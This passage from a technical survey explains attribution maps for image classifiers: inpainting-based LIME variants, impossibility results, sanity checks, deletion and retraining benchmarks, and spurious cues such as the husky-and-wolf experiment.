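| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

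Noise gave the best result by this measure, but the shape of the bird was still visible. A low figure therefore doesn't prove that the filling removed the evidence cleanly, because noise may just confuse the network. The figure for generated background is also well above chance, probably because the network can recognise some birds from their habitat.

Blurring is a problem for learned masks like Fong and Vedaldi's, which replace the removed parts of an image with a blurred version. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 images completely, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32. If a photograph is still recognisable when every pixel is blurred, blurring a small area is unlikely to show what the classification depends on.

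### Filling the gap with generated content

An inpainting model fills a gap in an image with content generated from the surrounding picture. Agarwal and Nguyen's LIME-G is a version of LIME that fills removed regions with the output of the inpainting model DeepFill instead of grey. They made the same change to the sliding-square and learned-mask methods, and report that the new maps were at least as accurate as the originals on three common benchmarks and less sensitive to the methods' settings.

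DeepFill can also add evidence where the photograph had none. When Agarwal and Nguyen removed a bird, DeepFill filled in the background convincingly. But when they kept the bird and removed everything else, it painted feathers and beaks into the background. LIME-G hides about half the patches, so it regularly has to fill in background from pieces of the object. The classifier's score for such a copy partly reflects bird features that DeepFill added.

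Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, replaced DeepFill with LaMa, a more recent model, and called their method LILI. One of their examples is a photograph that Inception V3 labels "band-aid". LILI ranked the band-aid as the most important patch, but LIME did not with any of the eight fixed colours they tried, which included black, the mean of the patch and the mean of its neighbours. They consider LILI's ranking a success because the network's gradient also pointed to the band-aid. That agreement is some evidence for LILI, although its ranking is also the one people would expect from the label.

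LaMa sometimes rebuilt the object that was meant to be removed. In a photograph of rose hips, the hidden patch didn't quite cover the fruit, and LaMa rebuilt all three from the slivers left around the edge. The classifier's probability stayed high because the rose hips were still in the image. LILI therefore enlarges each hidden patch by a few pixels. With eight extra pixels, the fruit disappeared and the probability dropped sharply.

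Lindl and colleagues also measured how realistic the altered copies were. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a network extracts from real and altered images. A lower score means the altered images are more realistic. LILI scored 6.7, ordinary LIME 30.5 and LIME-G 56.5, so by this measure the content DeepFill generated for LIME-G was less realistic than ordinary LIME's plain patches of mean colour. A good score doesn't show that a method removed anything, because an inpainting model that restored every photograph perfectly would also score very well.

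To test stability, they explained each of 100 ImageNet photographs ten times, with the same patches but different random masks. They compared the rankings of the ten patches with the largest average weights using Kendall's $W$, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings:

| Method | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.889 |
| LILI | 0.852 |
| LIME-G | 0.723 |

LIME's explanations were the most consistent with one another. Lindl and colleagues suggest that this is because LIME always fills a given patch with the same colour, whereas what an inpainting model fills in depends on which other patches are missing. The enlarged gaps also overlap their neighbours. LIME's figure is much better than the overlap of about 0.4 that Tan and colleagues found, but restricting the comparison to patches with large average weights makes agreement easier.

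LILI was less stable but did somewhat better on a test of compactness. The test crops the image to the smallest rectangle around the highlighted patches and gives a lower, better score when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises it. LILI averaged −1.82 with gaps three pixels larger, and LIME averaged −1.63. The typical spread between images was about 0.55, so the advantage is modest. On the researchers' hardware an explanation took about 4 seconds with LIME, 9 with LIME-G and 12 with LILI.

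Generated content also changes what the map measures. Grey shows the effect of removing a region's detail, while inpainting shows the effect of making the region look the way its surroundings suggest. If the program hides one patch of a snowy field, an inpainting model will probably paint more snow. The patch then gets a weight near zero, as it does with the mean colour, and the map again misses the spurious cue. Trying a second replacement is an easy way to find out whether a map depends on the first.

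### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that Shapley values and integrated gradients don't, in general, support two predictions that people often draw from attributions. One is that if a feature has a positive value, more of it would raise the score. The other is that a feature with a value of zero doesn't matter.

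The proof covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. The user wants to know how the score responds when one feature moves within a small interval around its present value. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the baseline, such as a black image, includes values outside that interval, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

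A pixel's attribution doesn't show how changing the pixel further would affect the score. Suppose an image has a single pixel with a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the baseline is black, and the score is 0.1 for black and 0.6 for the actual pixel. Completeness then requires an attribution of 0.5, however the score changes in between. In one model, the score might rise steadily with brightness, so brightening the pixel further would raise it. In a second, the score might peak at 0.9 halfway between black and the actual brightness and still be falling when it reaches 0.6, so brightening the pixel would lower it. In a third, the score might have levelled off at 0.6, so a slightly brighter pixel would get the same score.

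The theorem extends this to any number of features. Suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. The rule's sensitivity is the rate at which it is guaranteed to recognise the first kind, whatever the model, and its specificity is the same for the second kind. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, does equally well.

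This result concerns guarantees. It doesn't show that the inference fails for most trained networks or that the numbers in the three-patch table are wrong. It doesn't apply to gradients, because for a small enough change the gradient does show whether the score is sensitive to a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases, using random models of the form $ax^n - x$. Under some conditions on the baseline, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the slope in at least a quarter of cases.

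For the image experiments, they trained ten convolutional networks on each of three sets of small pictures: handwritten digits, clothing, and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They shifted the value of each pixel in a sample by up to 10% of its range in either direction, recorded the score, and checked whether attributions predicted it. Shapley values and integrated gradients did close to no better than guessing, as did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. The LIME in this test added noise to individual pixels, so the result doesn't show how well maps of whole patches would do. On tables of data, the local methods sometimes did much better than guessing.

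What users can still do is ask the classifier directly. To find out whether a pixel matters, Bilodeau and colleagues change it at random $n$ times and check whether the score ever moves by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$. If the pixel can move by up to $\delta$, and the score never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the pixel, the test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with a probability of at least

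$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a shift of 5% and a threshold of 1%, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. Most users would accept a weaker test, such as painting over the whole watermark in two or three ways. This takes two or three queries but covers only those replacements.

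*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run an equally good model that relies on the second. A faithful ranking then has to change from run to run. The paper's worked examples include tree-based models and financial data. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the problem probably affects images too.

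### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods. Twenty-two of them almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They mostly compared the top five to ten features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the values assigned to features were not comparable between methods.

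Krishna and colleagues then measured agreement on several kinds of data. For photographs, they explained the predictions of ResNet-18, a convolutional network. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked image regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

The contrast partly reflects the set-up. The regions were the object outlines supplied with PASCAL VOC images, and methods can more easily agree on the order of a few objects than of many thousands of pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP also fit the same kind of regression, whereas SmoothGrad estimates sensitivity and integrated gradients estimates contribution. The same division appeared in a seven-feature data set of criminal defendants. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed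 strongly.

Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME and integrated gradients can give similar results, at least for simple models. They added up the integrated gradients within each LIME patch and compared the five patches with the highest positive values from each method. For a network with a single hidden layer, the Jaccard index was 0.99. It fell to 0.71 for a 12-layer network on the same small images, and to 0.35 for Inception V3 on ImageNet photographs, or two to three shared patches out of five. Choosing patches at random would give about 0.05. Krishna and colleagues also suspect that disagreement grows with model complexity.

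They asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. The three-patch detectors suggest that it is better to decide on the question first. If someone wants to know whether covering a patch changes the label, the measured drop is the relevant result, and a different Shapley value doesn't contradict it because it measures something else.

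### Searching for the best mask or ranking

Two methods from 2026 explicitly choose a goal and then search for the map that achieves it. Gu and colleagues fix the number of regions $k$ in advance and search for the $k$ regions that best preserve the score. The usual greedy search repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. With the detector that needs all three patches, this search has no basis for choosing the first two, because the score doesn't rise until the third is added.

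The TRACE method evaluates whole masks. It draws many random masks with exactly $k$ visible regions, keeps those with the highest scores, and makes their regions more likely to be visible in the next round. If an image has 64 regions and $k$ is 10, a random mask has about one chance in 350 of including three particular regions, so the search can come across that combination.

A set that is sufficient for a prediction need not be necessary for it. Gu and colleagues used TRACE's mask to start a greedy ranking for ResNet-101. Insertion, the average score as regions are added in order of importance, improved from 0.841 to 0.848. But deletion, the average score as regions are removed in that order, rose from 0.130 to 0.142, and lower is better. The detector that needs only one patch shows how this can happen. One patch keeps its score at 1, but removing that patch has no effect.

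TRACE can also correct wrong answers from models that answer questions about images. On questions about whether an object is present, showing the model only the regions TRACE selected led to the right answer in 255 of 270 cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. TRACE chooses the mask using the model's own response, so this mainly shows that a mask leading to the right answer nearly always exists, and is weaker evidence about what caused the original mistake.

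Schinagl and colleagues train a second network, which they call AHA, to produce the map. AHA learns to rank the regions of an image so that the insertion score is high and the deletion score is low. Sorting has no useful gradient because a small change in a value usually leaves the order unchanged, so they replace it with a smooth approximation during training. Once trained, AHA produces a map for a vision transformer in 0.016 seconds, compared with 13.6 seconds for a method that runs a new search for every image.

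On ImageNet, the difference between the insertion and deletion scores was 0.473 for AHA, slightly below the 0.496 of the best competing method. Three more training steps on the image being explained raised it to 0.527. AHA optimises these scores directly, but Schinagl and colleagues say that other measures confirm the advantage. They acknowledge that both scores depend on what replaces the removed pixels and that each new classifier needs its own explainer. During training, they rank grid cells instead of single pixels, because otherwise the explainer might find scattered pixels whose removal confuses the classifier.

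AHA's maps follow the outlines of objects closely, which Schinagl and colleagues count as an advantage. But the explainer is built on DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network, and the sharp outlines may come from what DINOv3 learned about objects rather than from the classifier. One could check this by training explainers for two classifiers that rely on different cues in the same photographs. For example, if one classifier uses only the grass in a photograph of a cow, its map should not trace the cow.

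## Faithfulness: does the map describe the model?

An attribution map can follow the outline of a dog without depending on the classifier. An edge detector, which marks abrupt changes in brightness, also outlines the dog, using neither a classifier nor training data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the output of an edge detector with attribution maps for the Inception v3 network and found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. Someone who expects the classifier to rely on the dog could accept either picture as an explanation.

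Researchers usually have no correct map to compare against, so they test for properties a faithful map should have. For example, the map should change when the network changes, and covering the regions it ranks highest should lower the network's score.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and computed the map again for the same image. Random weights contain nothing learned from data, so a map that describes what the network learned should change. In one version, they started with the layer closest to the output and worked backwards in 17 steps until all of Inception v3 was random. In another, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

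Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the model's weights were randomised. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, and ranking the pixels by absolute attribution still gave a similar order. But the rank correlation for signed attributions fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, which a map of absolute values does not show.

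In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they reached over 95% accuracy on the training images. These networks had memorised arbitrary labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. The maps from integrated gradients changed, particularly in their signs, but the digit was still clearly recognisable in them.

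There are two reasons why the image shows through. One is the multiplication by the input, which copies the image's edges onto the map. The other reason lies in convolution itself. Adebayo and colleagues consider a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$, which sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest to get a score $\ell$. Its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

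where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area such as a clear sky, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge the values differ, and so does the gradient. Even a random filter therefore draws edges.

### Two replies

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail a sanity check. A photograph in ImageNet usually has one centred object, and an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may respond most strongly to the object because nothing else is there. If the trained network also relies on the object, the two networks' maps should look alike.

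They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the one from a certain group of classes. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the published example, both methods highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. So guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, although the earlier test didn't show this.

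Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. One common measure of how much a map changes is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. For patches $A$ and $B$, one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and the similarity is very low. A method that ignores the network and prints noise would therefore get an excellent score. Plain gradient maps are noisy, which gives them an advantage here.

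Binder and colleagues also show that a network with randomised top layers keeps some of the original's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, whatever the weights above them, and a faithful map should leave it blank before and after the randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer of one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

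The two kinds of test can give opposite rankings. Guided backpropagation changed less than plain gradients and integrated gradients under randomisation, which counts against it. But it did better than both when Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured the drop in score. This could happen if guided backpropagation mostly traces the object and the object happens to be what the network uses.

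Both replies accept that an explanation should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues recommend keeping the test as a yes-or-no check. If a map stays the same although the network's predictions have changed completely, it is poor evidence of what that network learned. A large change shows only that the weights affect the map. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a vision transformer designed to show the role of each patch, and takes the low similarity after randomisation to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That inference is too strong, because noise would also have produced low similarity.

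Researchers can also design a method with the test in mind. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that the map goes almost blank when any layer has random weights. This removes the misleading bird from those maps, but doesn't show that the map of the trained network is right.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion tests leave the network alone and change the image, removing or adding regions in the map's order of importance. With $N$ regions, the two results are

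$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x_{\text{del}}^{(k)}\big), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}\big)$$

where $x_{\text{del}}^{(k)}$ is the image without its top $k$ regions and $x_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}$ is the image with only those regions. They correspond to the areas under the two curves of scores. A faithful ranking should give a low deletion result and a high insertion result.

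A short example is the wolf classifier from the earlier sections, $f = 0.1 + 0.6S + 0.2SA$, where $S$ stands for snow and $A$ for the animal.

| Order of importance | Scores during deletion | Deletion | Scores during insertion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, animal, trees | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Snow, trees, animal | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.77 |
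| Animal, snow, trees | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.63 |

The third ranking looks most plausible for the label "wolf", but it has the worst results. Insertion can distinguish the first two rankings, but deletion can't, because once the snow is gone, nothing else affects the score.

Only the order of the regions affects the results. A map that gives snow, animal and trees weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0 gets the same results as one that gives them 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38, although the second suggests that the three matter almost equally.

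The two measures can also rank methods differently. When Schinagl and colleagues tested their trained explainer, AHA, on a vision transformer, it did slightly better than another method, TIS, on deletion (0.138 compared with 0.142) but worse on insertion (0.611 compared with 0.638).

### Masked images and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a classifier can lose just because masked images look unlike its training data. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the images, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because they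 looked unfamiliar.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is remove and retrain, or ROAR. It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels, trains a new network on the result and measures its accuracy. A larger drop suggests that the map is better at identifying important pixels. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. They trained five networks each time, for a total of about 1,350 training runs.

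Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, but two variants did far better than random. One averages the squared maps of the noisy copies, and the other, VarGrad, uses the variance of those maps.

Retraining solves one problem but changes what the test measures, because the new network may use features that the original ignored. Suppose a photograph has the same watermark in two corners and the original network reads only the left one. A faithful map highlights the left corner. When that corner is removed, the new network learns to read the right one, its accuracy stays high, and the faithful map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, so they remove pixels in stages and look for a sudden drop.

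The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which the label is the side of the image that contains an object. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on that side. The new network can learn to predict the label from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good map a poor score.

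They describe this with mutual information $I$, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask and $x'$ is the image after filling the holes, then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy of the retrained network. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask, and the third offsets the second if the mask is hard to recognise in the filled image. In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels add nothing and the mask reveals the whole one-bit label. If every hole has a conspicuous colour, the third term is zero, so the total is one bit even though the object is gone.

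Their correction, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the holes hard to detect by filling each removed pixel with an estimate based on its neighbours, plus a little noise. Rong and colleagues found that with this filling they could skip retraining without significantly changing the results, which cut computation by up to 99%. The ranking of methods also depended much less on whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first.

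*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD are both still biased towards blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found signs of this in an experiment on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own, more detailed method, but smoothing that method's maps removed the difference. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so a slightly better ROAR result may reflect only a map's smoothness.

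### A breast MRI study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied how the settings of such tests affect their results on medical images. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Their classifier, a vision transformer that processes a scan as a series of slices, labelled 57% of the 116 test scans correctly and recognised 53% of the malignant ones.

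They removed patches in four ways. "Black" and "white" patches had values ten standard deviations below or above the mean, outside the range of the test scans. A third version used the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the patch out of the transformer's calculation, so it requires no replacement colour. These are the deletion results for five of the rankings, where lower is better:

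| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers with class gradients, and Grad-SAM uses class gradients to weight attention maps. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over a feature map.

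With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random ranking, but with attention masking, Grad-CAM did far better than random. Someone who used only black patches might therefore conclude that none of the maps was faithful. The black patches probably disrupted the classifier wherever they were, since all the results in the black column are close to 0.33, the average across the three classes for a classifier that gave the same answer for every scan.

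The evidence is weaker that the replacement changes which method is best. Gradient Attention Rollout was narrowly ahead with black patches, Grad-CAM was ahead with white patches and the darkest value, and they tied with attention masking. Their 95% confidence intervals overlapped every time. Since both methods explained the same scans, comparing them scan by scan would have been more informative. The paper also gives two different deletion results (0.412 and about 0.445) for another method, GMAR, under what appears to be the same setting, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

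Poolpol and colleagues found a second pitfall in comparing class-specific maps with ordinary attention maps, which are the same for every class. The test measures confidence in only one class. For a fairer comparison, they averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion result under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random, while attention from the last layer scored 0.407. Most of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from class information. That information helps someone asking why a scan was labelled malignant, but the lead doesn't show that Grad-CAM is better at finding regions that matter to the network in general.

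The maps' appearance was again a poor guide to how well the methods did in the tests. In the published example of a malignant scan, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, but the methods' test results differed substantially. Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse of these, yet its test results were among the best.

Even a clear result may not carry over to another classifier. In the ImageNet comparison by Schinagl and colleagues, which also used vision transformers, Grad-CAM had the worst deletion result of all the methods, scoring 0.286 on one of the networks compared with 0.186 for integrated gradients. Anyone who needs a faithful map has to test the methods on the classifier they want to explain.

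### Images with known answers

Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs avoid the problem of replacement colours because the design of the task determines which half should matter. They applied the same idea to images of digits, adding a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the addition, each with 99% accuracy, so the correct map for the same picture depends on the network. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, whereas an edge detector would have outlined both shapes each time.

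This is more direct evidence than a deletion curve, but it depends on the network having solved the task as intended. With 99% accuracy, that is a safe assumption. The network for paired photographs reached only about 77%, so it may sometimes have relied on the wrong half, which a faithful map would then have highlighted. The answer is also coarse, since it identifies the espresso but not whether the network used the cup or the foam. Because Yona and Greenfeld judged examples by eye and both methods succeeded, their tasks don't show which method is better.

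Larger benchmarks extend the idea. CLEVR-XAI, a data set from 2022, is used to compare explanations with a known answer. Binder and colleagues cite it as one of several tests of whether a map's values fall in the right area. FunnyBirds, from 2023, contains computer-generated birds made of separate parts, so a program can remove a beak or a wing without leaving a hole.

Outlines that people draw around objects in ordinary photographs show where the object is, but they don't show which parts of the image the classifier uses, so they are not known answers in this sense. Artificial images have a different weakness, because a method that works on rectangles and circles may not work on X-rays.

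### Regions that cancel noise

Even when researchers know which region contains information about the label, a faithful map may highlight another one. Suppose a lesion adds 1 to the brightness of one region of an X-ray, but the exposure varies and adds an unknown amount to the whole film. An empty corner shows only the exposure. A classifier can subtract the corner from the region:

| Film | Region | Corner | Score |
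|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, high exposure | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Lesion, low exposure | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The corner has nothing to do with the disease, but the classifier depends on it. Painting the corner black (a value of 0) raises the healthy film's score from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the region and −1 for the corner, so a faithful map has to show both. Statisticians call a variable like the corner a suppressor variable because it suppresses noise in another variable.

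A doctor who sees the corner highlighted might wrongly conclude that it contains a sign of disease or that the classifier relies on a spurious cue. The doctor could test these conclusions by checking whether the corner's brightness alone predicts the diagnosis, but that requires labelled films as well as the map.

Suppressor variables also complicate the case for retraining. Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, generated by

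$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero for 12 of the 16 features, so only the other four contain information about the label, but all 16 share the noise $\eta$. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the informative features. They took this as evidence that the test without retraining is misleading.

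But a linear model fitted to these data generally gives the twelve features nonzero weights, because they help it estimate the shared noise and subtract it. Removing them damages that model, although a retrained model can cancel the noise using the other four. ROAR therefore correctly identifies the features that contain information about the label, while the test without retraining correctly shows that the original model depended on the others. The drop without retraining is relevant if the question is what a particular classifier uses, provided that the replacement isn't causing the drop.

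### Small changes to the image

A map is less useful if it applies only to one exact set of pixel values. Poolpol and colleagues cite two studies in which attribution maps changed in response to image changes too small for people to notice. According to Knab and colleagues, LIME has the same problem, in addition to its variation between runs.

A function with one input shows how this can happen:

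$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The second term never changes the output by more than 0.01, but the slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which is 11 at $x = 0$ and −9 at $x = 0.00314$. If $x$ is brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the step between these two points is smaller than the difference between neighbouring values in an 8-bit image. The output changes by only about 0.003 over that step, yet a gradient map would switch from strongly positive to strongly negative.

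Both gradients are correct, so an unstable map can still be faithful. But it describes only a tiny neighbourhood, which is rarely what the user wants to know about. SmoothGrad describes a larger one by averaging maps over slightly altered images. In this example, integrated gradients starting from 0 would also be stable, because its single attribution equals the change in the output.

Maps can also change because of factors that don't affect the model's decision. Suppose someone adds 0.2 to every pixel value and adjusts the network's first layer to subtract it. The scores and gradients stay the same for every picture, but gradient times input gives a different map because the inputs are larger. Hooker and colleagues mention a test that checks for this problem.

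Stability isn't evidence of faithfulness either, since an edge detector is very stable but doesn't use the model at all. Models can also be made to produce innocent-looking explanations, so a reassuring map is weak evidence about a model from an untrusted source.

### What a map supports after each test

| Test passed | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Random weights | The map depends on what the network learned |
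| Shuffled labels | The map depends on how the training images relate to their labels |
| Deletion | Removing the top regions with this replacement lowers the score faster than removing random ones |
| Insertion | The top regions restore the score faster than random ones |
| ROAR | The highlighted pixels contain information about the label that the remaining pixels can't fully replace |
| Known answers | The method found the right region for a network trained on an artificial task |
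| Small changes | The map also applies to images that look the same |

A map needs to pass several tests, because pure noise can pass the first and an edge detector can pass the last. Hooker and colleagues used both a random ranking and an edge detector as controls. Deletion tests should include both, because on photographs with one central object an edge detector might beat a random ranking without using any information about the network.

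The first two tests and the one with known answers assess a method, usually on images other than the one someone wants explained. The deletion, insertion and small-change tests can be run on that image itself. If a map of a breast scan passes them, and whatever replaces the removed areas doesn't itself disrupt the classifier, a caption could state that removing the marked area lowers this network's score for "malignant" more than removing other areas of the same size. A radiologist or a biopsy would still be needed to determine whether the area contains a tumour.

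## Finding classifiers that rely on the wrong part of the image

A faithful map shows which regions a classifier uses. Someone then has to decide whether it should be using them.

### When context becomes a fault

A classifier depends on a cue if changing only that cue changes the classifier's score. The cue is spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations where people will use the model. An attribution map can provide evidence that the classifier depends on a cue, but recognising the cue as spurious requires knowledge of the subject and of those situations.

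Context can be legitimate evidence. Suppose snow appears in 80% of wolf photographs and 20% of husky photographs. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{wolf} \mid \text{snow})}{P(\text{husky} \mid \text{snow})} = \frac{P(\text{wolf})}{P(\text{husky})} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2}$$

so snow multiplies the odds of a wolf by four, and a good classifier for these photographs would take that into account. By the same reasoning, the absence of snow divides the odds by four. Now suppose a wildlife park uses the classifier in summer. None of its pictures contains snow, so the absence of snow no longer distinguishes wolves from huskies, but the classifier still divides the odds by four. If the animal itself favours "wolf" by three to one, the odds fall to three to four and the label is "husky". The classifier works exactly as before, and only the photographs have changed.

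### The husky and wolf experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier for the best-known demonstration that explanations can expose a spurious cue. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

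The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators judged, by majority, whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

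| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Twelve students mentioned snow before seeing the explanations, helped by the classifier's two mistakes, which both pointed to the snow. Only two failed to mention it afterwards, so at least 13 must have mentioned it for the first time then. That is a large change for a small group. But every student saw the explanations, so there was no control group to show how many would have noticed the snow just by looking at the ten photographs again.

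The fall in trust is harder to interpret. The students never judged a good classifier, so we can't tell from the experiment whether explanations make people distrust only bad models or models in general. Snow is also an easy cue to find, because it fills a visible area and the students already knew about spurious correlations. The researchers didn't need LIME to show that the classifier depended on snow, since they had built it that way and checked it on the 60 photographs.

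### Cues that nobody planted

Researchers often call reliance on an unintended cue the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing a face. Hiding the face was the decisive test because it removed the suspected cue without changing the question.

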